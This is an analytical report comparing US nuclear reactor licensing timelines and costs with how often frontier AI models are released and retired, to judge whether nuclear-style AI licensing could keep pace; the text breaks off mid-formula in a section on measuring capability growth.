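# Reactor review times and frontier AI release cycles: could licensing keep pace?

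## How reactors are licensed, and what licensing an AI model would mean

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, and the agency has usually taken years to decide. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, reported NRC estimates of three to four years for the quicker of two main routes and six to seven for the slower. The companies that build the most capable AI models replace them every few months, and no law requires an agency to approve the replacement. A legal scholar and a former OpenAI safety lead have wanted AI regulated in roughly the way reactors are, as did OpenAI's chief executive for a time. Opponents mostly argue that a developer would have moved on to another model, or lost ground to its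 rivals, before the regulator finished. The strength of that argument depends on how long reviews take, how long models stay current, and what the license would cover.

### What the NRC approves, and in what order

The original licensing route, set out in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, has two steps. First, a company gets a construction permit, which lets it build a reactor at a named site but not load fuel or run it. To apply, it files a preliminary safety analysis report covering the design, the site, possible accidents and emergency plans. When the plant is substantially complete, the company applies for an operating license with a final report on the plant as built and a set of technical specifications, which are the limits within which operators must keep the reactor. Lutz and White (2024), in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, report that 92 of the 94 commercial reactors now operating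 were licensed this way. They credit the route with flexibility, since building can start before the design is final. However, rules may change during construction, and a legal challenge to the operating license can delay the opening of a plant that is already built.

In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, Part 52, centered on a combined license that covers both building a reactor and later running it. The application needs essentially the same information as one for an operating license, so the applicant has to do most of the design work before construction. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the application also specifies inspections and tests, with criteria for passing them. The owner may operate the plant only after the NRC has verified that it meets those criteria.

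A reactor vendor can also seek a design certification, which approves a design independently of any site. The NRC grants one by writing the design into its own regulations. Later applicants for combined licenses can then cite the certified design, and the NRC does not reopen the questions it settled during certification. In exchange, the design becomes hard to change. The NRC can modify it only if the design violated the rules in force when it was certified, or if public safety requires a change. The NRC's *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* lists seven certified designs, the earliest from May 1997. Similarly, an early site permit approves a site before its owner has chosen a reactor.

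The periods in the table come from Lutz and White and from the NRC.

| Approval | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Building a reactor at a named site | As the permit specifies, up to 40 years |
| Operating license | Loading fuel and running the reactor | Up to 40 years, renewable |
| Combined license | Building, then running once the plant meets set criteria | 40 years from the NRC's finding that it meets them, renewable |
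| Design certification | Citing the design in later applications | 15 years, renewable |
| Early site permit | Citing the site in later applications | Up to 20 years, renewable |

Most of these reviews follow a similar course. Developers of new designs usually talk to NRC staff well before they apply. The staff take about 30 days to check that an application is complete enough to review, a stage called the acceptance review. The safety, environmental and financial reviews follow, during which the staff can ask the applicant for more information. Lutz and White note that these exchanges can become lengthy, particularly when the two sides misunderstand each other. The staff write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation. According to a rule notice in the Federal Register (2026), construction permits, early site permits and combined licenses also need a mandatory hearing, and members of the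 public can petition for a contested hearing on specific objections. The commissioners vote at the end of the process for a permit or license.

Several of these steps changed in 2026. Contested hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review. Under an October rule, they will start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection for hearing (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, used to review every application to build or operate a plant. The NRC is now narrowing that work to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A new optional rulebook, Part 53, took effect on April 29, according to the law firm Hogan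 Lovells. It keeps largely the same kinds of approval. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists eight, including all five in the table. In July the agency also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation.

### Frontier models and their release

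A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer creates it in a training run, a long computation on many specialized chips that sets the model's internal numbers, known as weights. After more training and testing, the developer decides who can use the model.

Developers tend to release models in stages. A developer may use a model internally, then offer it to a few selected customers, then open it to anyone through an app or a programming interface. Some developers publish the weights for download, after which they cannot withdraw the model. "Release" on its own means general availability, and "limited release" means access for selected customers only. The distinction already matters in US policy. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal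 Register, 2026), provides for "trusted partners" who would get early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. It also directs officials to help critical services such as rural hospitals and community banks use such models for defense where appropriate. Critical services can therefore be using a model before its general release.

### Four things an AI license could attach to

A reactor license covers a particular plant at a particular site. An AI model can run in many data centers at once and change from month to month, so a legislature would first have to decide what a license would cover.

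A regulator could license the training run, so that a developer would need permission before starting it, much as a utility needs a construction permit before building a reactor. The regulator would judge plans, because there would be no model to test yet. A slow review would delay training, and the developer might be paying for idle chips in the meantime, but no finished model would lose value while waiting for approval.

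Licensing the finished model is closer to design certification, because the regulator examines one product and the approval covers it for every customer. Review time does the most harm here, since the model is already built and competitors keep improving theirs while it waits. The law would also have to define how much change makes a new model that needs a new license, because developers retrain their models, attach new tools and adjust safeguards after release. The NRC handles the same problem by holding a certified design nearly fixed for 15 years, which would not work for a company that expects to replace its product within a year.

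A deployment license would cover a particular use or kind of access, such as public access to a model that can find software flaws. Its closest reactor equivalent is the operating license. While an application was pending, the developer could keep selling the model for uses that needed no license or already had one, so a delay would close off only part of the market. But a single model might need several approvals, and a backlog of applications could become a new source of delay.

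Finally, a regulator could license the developer. It would examine the company's safety practices and then let it release models without a full review of each. Review time would matter mainly when the company applied for or renewed its license. The risk is that an approved company could release a dangerous model to customers before the regulator had looked at it. Reactor licensing offers little precedent for this approach. The eight approvals on Morgan Lewis's list concern sites, designs, manufacturing, construction and operation, and none is a general license for a company. The NRC does check whether an applicant has the skills and the money, but it repeats that check for each license application.

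A law could combine these choices, as reactor approvals do, for example by licensing developers and also requiring separate permission for the riskiest deployments. The objection that licensing is too slow for AI is strongest against a license for each finished model, and anyone making or answering it needs to specify which kind of license they mean.

### Who has wanted nuclear-style licensing

The best-known proposal dates from May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away (quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a looser version, in which the government would consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. The two versions cover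 different things, since an "effort" might be a training run or the whole company behind it, while the second version applies to models.

Two years later, at a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman argued the other side. Asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to America's chances in the AI race, he replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to a machine transcript from Coconote. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders. Altman's reasoning was about competition. He said American influence depends on having the technology that people most want. This objection differs from the worry that models would be obsolete by the time they were approved, because even a review short enough to leave a model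 current could let a rival reach customers first.

OpenAI's position in 2026 seems to lie between the two. According to a summary by Leodex, the company supports mandatory federal evaluations of the most powerful models but opposes any requirement for advance approval. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process".

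Others have also compared AI regulation to nuclear regulation. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) starts from the existence of the NRC and calls for a counterpart for AI, preferably with five members and some independence from the president. He leaves its strength open, saying it could be weak or "extraordinarily powerful". A former safety lead at OpenAI went further on pace. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* that this person wants frontier releases to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", a view that does not treat a long review as a defect in itself.

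Nuclear-style regulation does not have to mean licensing every model, however. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, borrows the Department of Energy's practice of sorting nuclear hazards into levels, each with its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while models are being built. Only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to pass independent tests before deployment. This plan would remove much of the timing problem, because examination would run alongside development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, says industry and government may be converging on a different approach, based on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokerage firms.

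The United States has no mandatory license for AI models. Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary arrangements, and its section on frontier models disclaims any authority to make companies get a license, permit or "preclearance" before they develop a new model, publish it or supply it to others. This wording covers training runs, finished models and deployments. It does not mention developers, but it would presumably also cover a rule requiring a company to hold a license before developing a model. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under that section, but Congress can still pass a licensing law.

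### Review time and release interval

Review time is the time from when the regulator accepts a complete application to when it makes its final decision. Release interval is the time between one developer's successive public releases of its leading model. Published figures for both vary in the start and end points they use.

Two official targets for reactor reviews are both 18 months but cover different periods. The NRC's current schedule gives its staff 18 months from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. (Earlier NRC milestones allowed 42 months for certifying a conventional water-cooled design and 30 for a combined license that cited a certified one.) Executive Order 14300, a 2025 order on reforming the agency, sets a limit of 18 months from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision on the application (Daily Compilation of Presidential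 Documents, 2025). That decision comes later than the safety evaluation, after a mandatory hearing and a vote by the commissioners. Lutz and White give 30 days for the acceptance review and an expected eight weeks for the hearing under a 2024 reform. With an 18-month safety review, these add up to nearly 21 months, so the NRC could miss the order's deadline even if its staff finished the safety evaluation on schedule.

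Review times also look longer when they include talks held before the application. Kairos Power began discussing its salt-cooled reactor technology with the NRC in March 2018 and received a construction permit for a test reactor, Hermes, in December 2023. That is five years and nine months, but for much of that time the NRC had no application to review. Totals for the two-step route can also mislead, because they cover two separate reviews and the construction between them.

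Release intervals are also ambiguous. A company may announce a model one month, offer it to selected customers the next and open it to everyone later, so mixing these dates will make the interval look too short or too long. Counting minor updates as new models shortens the interval. One developer's interval is also longer than the time any model leads the field. If three companies each released a new best model every six months, evenly spaced, the lead would change every two months. The government's 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 also need careful interpretation, because they come before a model's limited release to other trusted partners, and general availability may follow later still.

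## How long NRC reviews take and what they cost

In September 2026 the NRC permitted the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, to build a small reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By the agency's count, the review took 14 months, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TVA had already spent more than three years discussing the project with NRC staff before the review began, and it still needs an operating license before it can load fuel. The NRC has published dates for most of the steps, so it is fairly easy to see where the time went.

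### From first talks to permit at Clinch River

TVA's longest step was its pre-application talks with NRC, which lasted 38 months, from February 2022 to April 2025, according to NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application*. A company can use such talks to get feedback from NRC staff on parts of its safety case and learn what evidence they will want, and it pays for the staff's time.

TVA filed in the spring of 2025, and formal review began in July. NRC staff reviewed safety and environmental impact in parallel and issued the final environmental statement in April 2026, nine months into the review (NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1; Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (2026)). The statement supplemented earlier work, because TVA had held an early site permit for Clinch River since 2019 that had already settled questions of environmental impact and emergency planning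 at the site. TVA applied for that permit in 2016, and the 14 months exclude that earlier review, which took more than three years.

NRC staff can question an applicant in several written rounds, so a single disputed calculation can take months. This process seems to have gone well at Clinch River. *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (Vivanco, 2026), a letter from the NRC's lead project manager to TVA, credited "frequent and productive engagements" and a streamlined process. The staff had planned to issue the final safety evaluation by November 2026 and brought it forward to June, 11 months after formal review began. *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the staff recommended that the commissioners grant the permit.

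The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards normally studies the staff's findings before the final safety evaluation comes out, so its work falls within the same period. The committee probably had fewer novel issues to examine for the Clinch River reactor than for the other reactors the NRC approved in 2026, because Clinch River's design is water-cooled and builds on one the agency had already certified.

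The permit took another three months after the safety evaluation. On August 13 the NRC held the mandatory hearing in a new format, an evening session in Oak Ridge with a brief staff presentation and an extended question period. The NRC (2026) described the format as a way to involve the public earlier. The decision came in September.

The project took about 55 months from first talks to permit, and the formal review took a quarter of that time. The NRC was not responsible for all the remaining months, because TVA and the reactor's vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi, would have needed some of them to develop the design and plan the project even without a regulator.

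### Review times from 2008 to 2026

Every period in the table starts when the NRC accepted the application. The end points differ, and so do the approvals.

| Project | Approval | Accepted | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined license | May 2008 | License, February 2012 | 3 years 8 months |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | Combined license | November 2008 | License, May 2015 | 6 years 5 months |
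| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | Combined license | September 2009 | License, April 2018 | 8 years 7 months |
| NuScale, first design | Design certification | March 2017 | Safety evaluation, August 2020 | About 42 months |
| NuScale, first design | Design certification | March 2017 | Certification in force, February 2023 | 5 years 11 months |
| NuScale, US460 design | Standard design approval | July 2023 | Approval, May 2025 | 22 months |
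| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | Construction permit | May 2024 | Permit, March 2026 | 22 months |
| Clinch River 1, Tennessee | Construction permit | July 2025 | Permit, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit | May 2025 | Permit, November 2026 | 18 months |

The first three rows cover large conventional reactors, whose review times varied widely. The NRC licensed Vogtle in under four years. Fermi 3 took much longer, partly because its owner had chosen a design that the NRC did not certify until late 2014. Natural gas also became cheap while these applications were pending, so some utilities no longer had reason to hurry. Some reviews took more than five years, but the NRC was not always responsible for their length.

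Critics of the NRC cite NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, more than any other case, and they give its review time as either 42 months or seven years. The 42 months cover the technical review, from acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation. The NRC then took another two and a half years to write the design into its regulations, which required a proposed rule, public comments and a vote. The seven-year figure appears to come from subtracting 2016, when NuScale filed, from 2023, when the certification took effect. But NuScale filed on the last day of 2016, so the actual interval was a little under six years and two months.

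By the time the certification of its 50-megawatt reactor module took effect, NuScale was already replacing the design. A few weeks earlier, around New Year 2023, the company had applied for approval of a 77-megawatt version, the US460. The NRC (2025) reports that it reviewed the new version in 22 months, two months ahead of schedule and 13 percent under budget. That is about half the 42 months the first review took, for a design that NRC staff already largely knew. The comparison excludes the rest of the first design's certification because a standard design approval does not require the NRC to write a new regulation.

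Kemmerer is a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build. According to the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, the NRC accepted the application on May 14, 2024, expected the safety evaluation to take 27 months, and issued the evaluation on December 1, 2025. The NRC (2026) says this technical review took "less than 18 months", although those dates are slightly more than 18 months apart. The hearing and final decision took another three months, and the NRC issued the permit on March 9, 2026 (NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit and Record of Decision* (2026)). The NRC missed its revised target of the end of 2025 by three months but beat its original timeline by five (ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*).

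The last step of the Long Mott review was faster. The chemical company Dow wants four gas-cooled reactors there to supply its Seadrift site with electricity and steam. A Dow subsidiary applied for a construction permit in March 2025, and the NRC completed the safety evaluation on October 30, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Patel (2026) reported in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* that the permit came ten days later, on November 9. The NRC had never before approved a pebble-bed core, in which the fuel is loose balls, or a design that is refueled while running.

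None of the three permits issued in 2026 allows a reactor to operate. Vogtle's license covered both construction and operation, so comparing its 44-month review with the 14-month review at Clinch River exaggerates the improvement. TVA must still apply for an operating license, and the NRC's current milestone for that review is 18 months. If the NRC meets that milestone, the two Clinch River reviews will total 32 months, although the second can overlap with construction. The second review will also be harder, because the staff will have to judge a finished design.

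### Why the reviews got shorter

Two changes in national policy came before the 2026 permits. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. The act also cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order sets the 18-month limit for new reactors and a one-year limit for decisions on whether to keep existing ones running. It also calls for staff cuts, though the teams that license new reactors may grow.

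The NRC changed its milestones to 18 and 12 months on the day of the order. These are still targets, and the NRC has left binding deadlines to "a future rulemaking". The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) interprets the order's "first required step" as acceptance of a complete application, so pre-application talks and the acceptance review don't count toward the limit. By this reading, the Clinch River and Long Mott reviews met the limit. The Kemmerer review exceeded it by about four months, but the NRC had accepted that application a year before the order.

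Kemmerer is the best evidence of what the order achieved, because the NRC had set a schedule for the review beforehand. The agency finished the safety evaluation eight or nine months early, which it attributes in part to the lighter advisory committee review and more efficient environmental review that the order directed. It also reports that environmental reviews for new reactors in general became 35 percent shorter and 40 percent cheaper. These are the NRC's own assessments of its work. The early finish could also reflect slack in the original schedule or the years TerraPower spent talking to the staff before it applied.

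The order probably isn't the whole explanation at the other two sites either. Clinch River already had its site permit, and X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, credits reforms Congress mandated over the past six years. NuScale's second review was almost over when Trump signed the order.

The NRC has been finishing reviews faster with fewer staff by spending fewer hours on each application. It credits dedicated review teams, better guidance and more standardized applications. Its fee rule budgets for about 1,582 full-time positions in direct regulatory work, 121 fewer than the year before, mainly because of a federal program that encouraged employees to resign. For Clinch River, the staff cut their estimate of the hours needed by about a third, from 25,000 to 16,500. The NRC assumes that each employee spends 1,481 hours a year on direct work, so the revised figure equals roughly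 11 people working for one year. At the end of 2025 the agency was preparing for ten more applications. Ten reviews of this size would take about 110 person-years, which seems manageable for the agency as a whole, but they could delay one another if they all needed the same few specialists.

Several reforms came too late to affect these permits. The new rule on contested hearings dates from October 30, 2026, and applies only to hearing opportunities that open after it takes effect. It sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. Newsroom America reports that the NRC aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, whereas earlier hearings often took years. The advisory committee's narrower role became an NRC rule only in November, although the staff had already shortened the committee's part in the Kemmerer review.

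The NRC met its 18-month schedule for two reactors but missed the 18-month deadline that Executive Order 14300 set for rewriting its regulations. The order required the agency to propose all the changes within nine months and issue the final rules by November 23, 2026. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) counted 27 planned rulemakings, of which it had finished five and proposed seven more. Between June and October it issued final rules on fees, contested hearings and NRC reviews of designs that the Energy or War Department has already authorized. The July overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal, however, as were other major changes. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected final rules to keep appearing "deeper into next calendar year".

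### The dispute over rigor and independence

Critics say that the NRC now reviews reactors less carefully and that it has lost its independence from the president. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in December 2025 that the staff could only have finished the Kemmerer review so quickly by setting aside unresolved safety issues or leaving them for the operating license. But Nieh told Reuters that the timelines are goals and that the staff will take longer when safety requires it. The NRC also maintains that the new hearing rule doesn't change the safety standards for applicants.

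Review times alone cannot show whether a shorter review means less waste, less scrutiny or some of each. Some postponement is normal in two-step licensing, because a construction permit rests on a preliminary design. Lyman's point is stronger if the NRC discovers a serious flaw after the owner has spent billions of dollars on the plant, when everyone involved will be under pressure to accept it. The operating-license reviews will provide better evidence, because they should show whether the staff missed or put off anything important.

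Murphy quotes a September 2026 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, which found that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit changes in regulation to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected the conclusion, saying that the NRC follows general administration policy like other executive agencies, but "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". His answer fits decisions on individual reactors better than it fits the rules, because a White House that approves the rules influences every later license, even if it never comments on a particular plant. Trump had also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

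The order also directs the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. A regulator could adopt an 18-month limit without either change. Since the NRC is pursuing all three changes at once, it will be hard to tell later which one caused any decline in safety.

### What the NRC charges

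The NRC bills applicants by the hour. It calculates the rate by dividing its relevant costs by the hours its staff spend on direct work. For fiscal year 2026, the rate is $788.9 million divided by about 2.34 million hours, or $337 an hour, up from $318. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for qualifying work, because the ADVANCE Act excludes overhead from their rate. The NRC usually charges extra for work done by contractors.

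The 16,500 hours estimated for the Clinch River review would cost $5.6 million at the standard rate and $2.5 million at the reduced rate. Adding $1.4 million for contractors brings the totals to about $7 million and $4 million. The actual bill will differ because the NRC charged for part of the work at earlier rates. Neither total includes the pre-application talks or the review of the site permit.

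A desire for fees is a weak explanation for the NRC's long reviews, although Executive Order 14300 accuses the agency of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". By law the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from industry, apart from certain excluded activities. It expects only $188 million of the $819 million it needs in 2026 to come from fees for specific services. The rest comes from annual fees, mostly on plants and companies that already hold licenses. If the staff billed fewer hours, the NRC would collect more through annual fees. But hourly billing does mean that applicants pay for the NRC's inefficiency and that the agency has had little financial reason to hurry.

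Since October 1, 2026, the NRC has therefore capped the fees for each review. It sets a maximum for each type of application and a lower one for an application that looks simpler. It can raise the cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a substantial delay or extra cost that a diligent applicant could have prevented. If the NRC exceeds the cap, neither the applicant nor existing license holders pay the difference.

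The Nuclear Innovation Alliance objected to the fee caps, saying that the law bases fees on the hours of staff time required and gives the NRC only limited authority to waive them. Other commenters warned that staff might avoid work likely to exceed a cap, or that applicants might drag out their dealings with the agency. The NRC disagreed and said it would complete a review even after its fees reached the cap. The caps are too new for anyone to know who is right.

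### What applicants spend themselves

Preparing an application can cost far more than the NRC's review of it. NuScale has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor developing the information for its first certification, while the industry has a target of $10 million. NuScale's application ran to about 12,000 pages, plus 14 separate technical reports.

The $10 million target and NuScale's $500 million probably do not cover the same work. At the standard hourly rate, $10 million buys just under 30,000 hours of NRC staff time, more than the agency first expected to need at Clinch River. The target is realistic if it means the NRC's charges for reviewing a fairly familiar reactor. Designing and testing a new kind of reactor would cost more than that even without a regulator. NuScale's figure includes engineering that any sensible customer would have demanded, such as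 evidence that the reactor stays cool in an accident. It also includes analysis and documentation produced only because the NRC required them. Without a breakdown, the figure is best treated as an upper limit on what the application cost NuScale.

Later projects can avoid repeating some of this work. The NRC approved Hermes 2, a test reactor very similar to Kairos Power's first Hermes, in ten months and with 60 percent fewer resources.

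### What a delay costs

A longer review also costs the applicant money, and the amount depends heavily on how much it has already spent. Suppose a company pays 8 percent a year for capital and has spent $200 million on design, site work and early orders for a $4 billion plant by the time it applies for a construction permit. Its project team costs $60 million a year. If the review takes a year longer than planned, the company pays $16 million to finance the money already spent and $60 million to keep the team, or $76 million in all.

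Now suppose the year's delay comes at the operating-license stage, when the plant is complete. Financing $4 billion for a year costs $320 million. With the same team, the total is $380 million, five times as much for a delay of the same length. (Adding a full year of lost electricity sales would be double counting, because the owner sells that electricity later, and the financing charge already reflects the wait.)

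Both figures are much larger than the NRC's fees. In the cheaper case, each month of delay costs about $6.3 million, nearly as much as the entire Clinch River review at the standard rate. An applicant would therefore save more if the review ended two months sooner than if it were free. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, particularly the size of the team. A company that can move its engineers to another project while it waits would lose much less.

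### How much of a reactor's cost comes from the review

On the same assumptions, NRC fees of $7 million amount to less than 0.2 percent of the cost of the plant. A year's delay before construction adds 1.9 percent, and four years would add nearly 8 percent, ignoring compound interest. That is significant, but American reactors have gone over budget by far more. Vogtle's two new units were originally estimated to cost about $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, roughly seven years late. The NRC had issued the license in February 2012, so its review time cannot explain the problems that followed. The builders started with an incomplete design, had to redo faulty work, and lost their main contractor, Westinghouse, to bankruptcy in 2017.

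Regulation can still raise costs after a license is issued, or through rules that apply to every plant. The physicist Bernard Cohen, an advocate of nuclear power, made the best-known case for this in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He estimated that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. In his account, new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Rules also changed during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Very little of this depends on how long the NRC takes to review an application, since the same design would need as much steel and concrete even if it were approved in a week.

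More recent research attributes less of the rise in construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of US plants over five decades. In its analysis, "soft" factors such as labor supervision accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, which hold in radioactive material, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. Labor productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

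Cohen and Eash-Gates disagree less than their main findings suggest. Safety rules cause some of the supervision and lost productivity, for example when workers wait for an inspector to sign off on a weld. A researcher can count that time as a management or a regulatory cost, and no accounting method separates the two cleanly. Neither study identifies the length of the licensing review as a main cause of high costs. If Cohen is right, other parts of Executive Order 14300, such as its restrictions on requiring design changes after construction begins, could save more money than the 18-month limit.

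Studies of completed plants leave out the plants that were never built. A utility that cannot tell whether a review will take four years or nine may never apply, and construction cost data will not reflect that decision. Predictable reviews could therefore matter more than the cost estimates suggest. The 2026 permits are an early test, and so far approval has not led to construction at two of the three sites. TVA has set no construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating who will share the costs. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision on Long Mott in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start the plant early in the next decade.

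## How often frontier AI models are replaced, and how long testing them takes

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and its successor, GPT-5.6, reached the general public on July 9, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*. That is an interval of 77 days, counted to general release because most customers could not switch before then. A few selected partners got GPT-5.6 after 64 days, when OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26, but the government held the model back from everyone else for another 13 days.

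### Release dates from mid-2025 to December 2026

The table uses the same method for the most capable model each of three developers offered to the public. It includes previews that anyone could use, because Google often sells a leading model as a "preview" for months. It leaves out smaller versions, coding-only models and models reserved for selected customers.

The launch dates for Anthropic's models from Opus 4.8 onward are inferred from the company's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest day it might retire each model. For Opus 4.6, that day is exactly a year after launch, and the table's dates for the newer models are based on assuming the same gap.

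| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | About 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 50 to 90 |
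| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 69 |
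| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | November 18, 2025 | 154 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | February 19, 2026 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 4 | By late October 2026 | Up to 250 |

Anthropic's median interval between launches is 70 days. The shortest, 12 days, is a little misleading because Fable 5 started a new tier above Opus. Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 around the start of July after a government hold, but using that date lowers the median by only a day. OpenAI's median is between eight and eleven weeks. The range is this wide because its last two launches have only approximate dates.

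Google's median time between leading models is about five months, based on only three intervals. It would fall to about four months if Gemini 3.5 Flash counted as a leading model. Google had this smaller model on sale by June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), but in July The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* still compared OpenAI's new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

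Put together, the three companies released a new leading model about every 26 days between August 2025 and November 2026.

If minor versions are left out, the gap between a developer's releases is much longer, at roughly a year. GPT-6 came about 13 months after GPT-5, and Fable 5 came a little over a year after Anthropic's first Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. Gemini 4 followed Gemini 3 within about 11 months.

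However, developers choose their own version numbers, which are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a minor version number but called it "a next-generation model" in the title of its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6, also a minor version, could manage software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. The shorter intervals are therefore the better measure of how soon a more capable model arrives, although they include some small improvements.

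### How long a replaced model stays in use

Developers keep selling old models long after they launch new ones. Anthropic first deprecates a model, closing it to new customers, and later retires it, after which requests to it fail (endoflife.date tracks both dates). *Anthropic models*, a reference page on the company's products, lists a minimum of 60 days' notice before retirement.

Opus 4.1 replaced Opus 4 in August 2025, but Opus 4 stayed available until June 15, 2026, ten months later. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that automated workflows would fail after that date unless customers switched models. The cheaper Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months from launch to its retirement on November 30, 2026. Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 until at least February 2027, almost ten months after Opus 4.7 replaced it. Google's practice looks similar. In April, Google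 Cloud (2026) scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement for October 16, 2026, 11 months after Gemini 3 Pro appeared.

So a model might be its developer's best for ten weeks and remain on sale for most of the following year. These dates show only how long a model is available, and many customers presumably switch to a newer one sooner. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, which suggests that old models still use enough computing power to limit what is available for new ones.

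### How fast capability grows between releases

Release intervals don't measure how much better each new model is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this by comparing models with people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. The longer a task takes a person, the less often a model tends to succeed. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its basic form is

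p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

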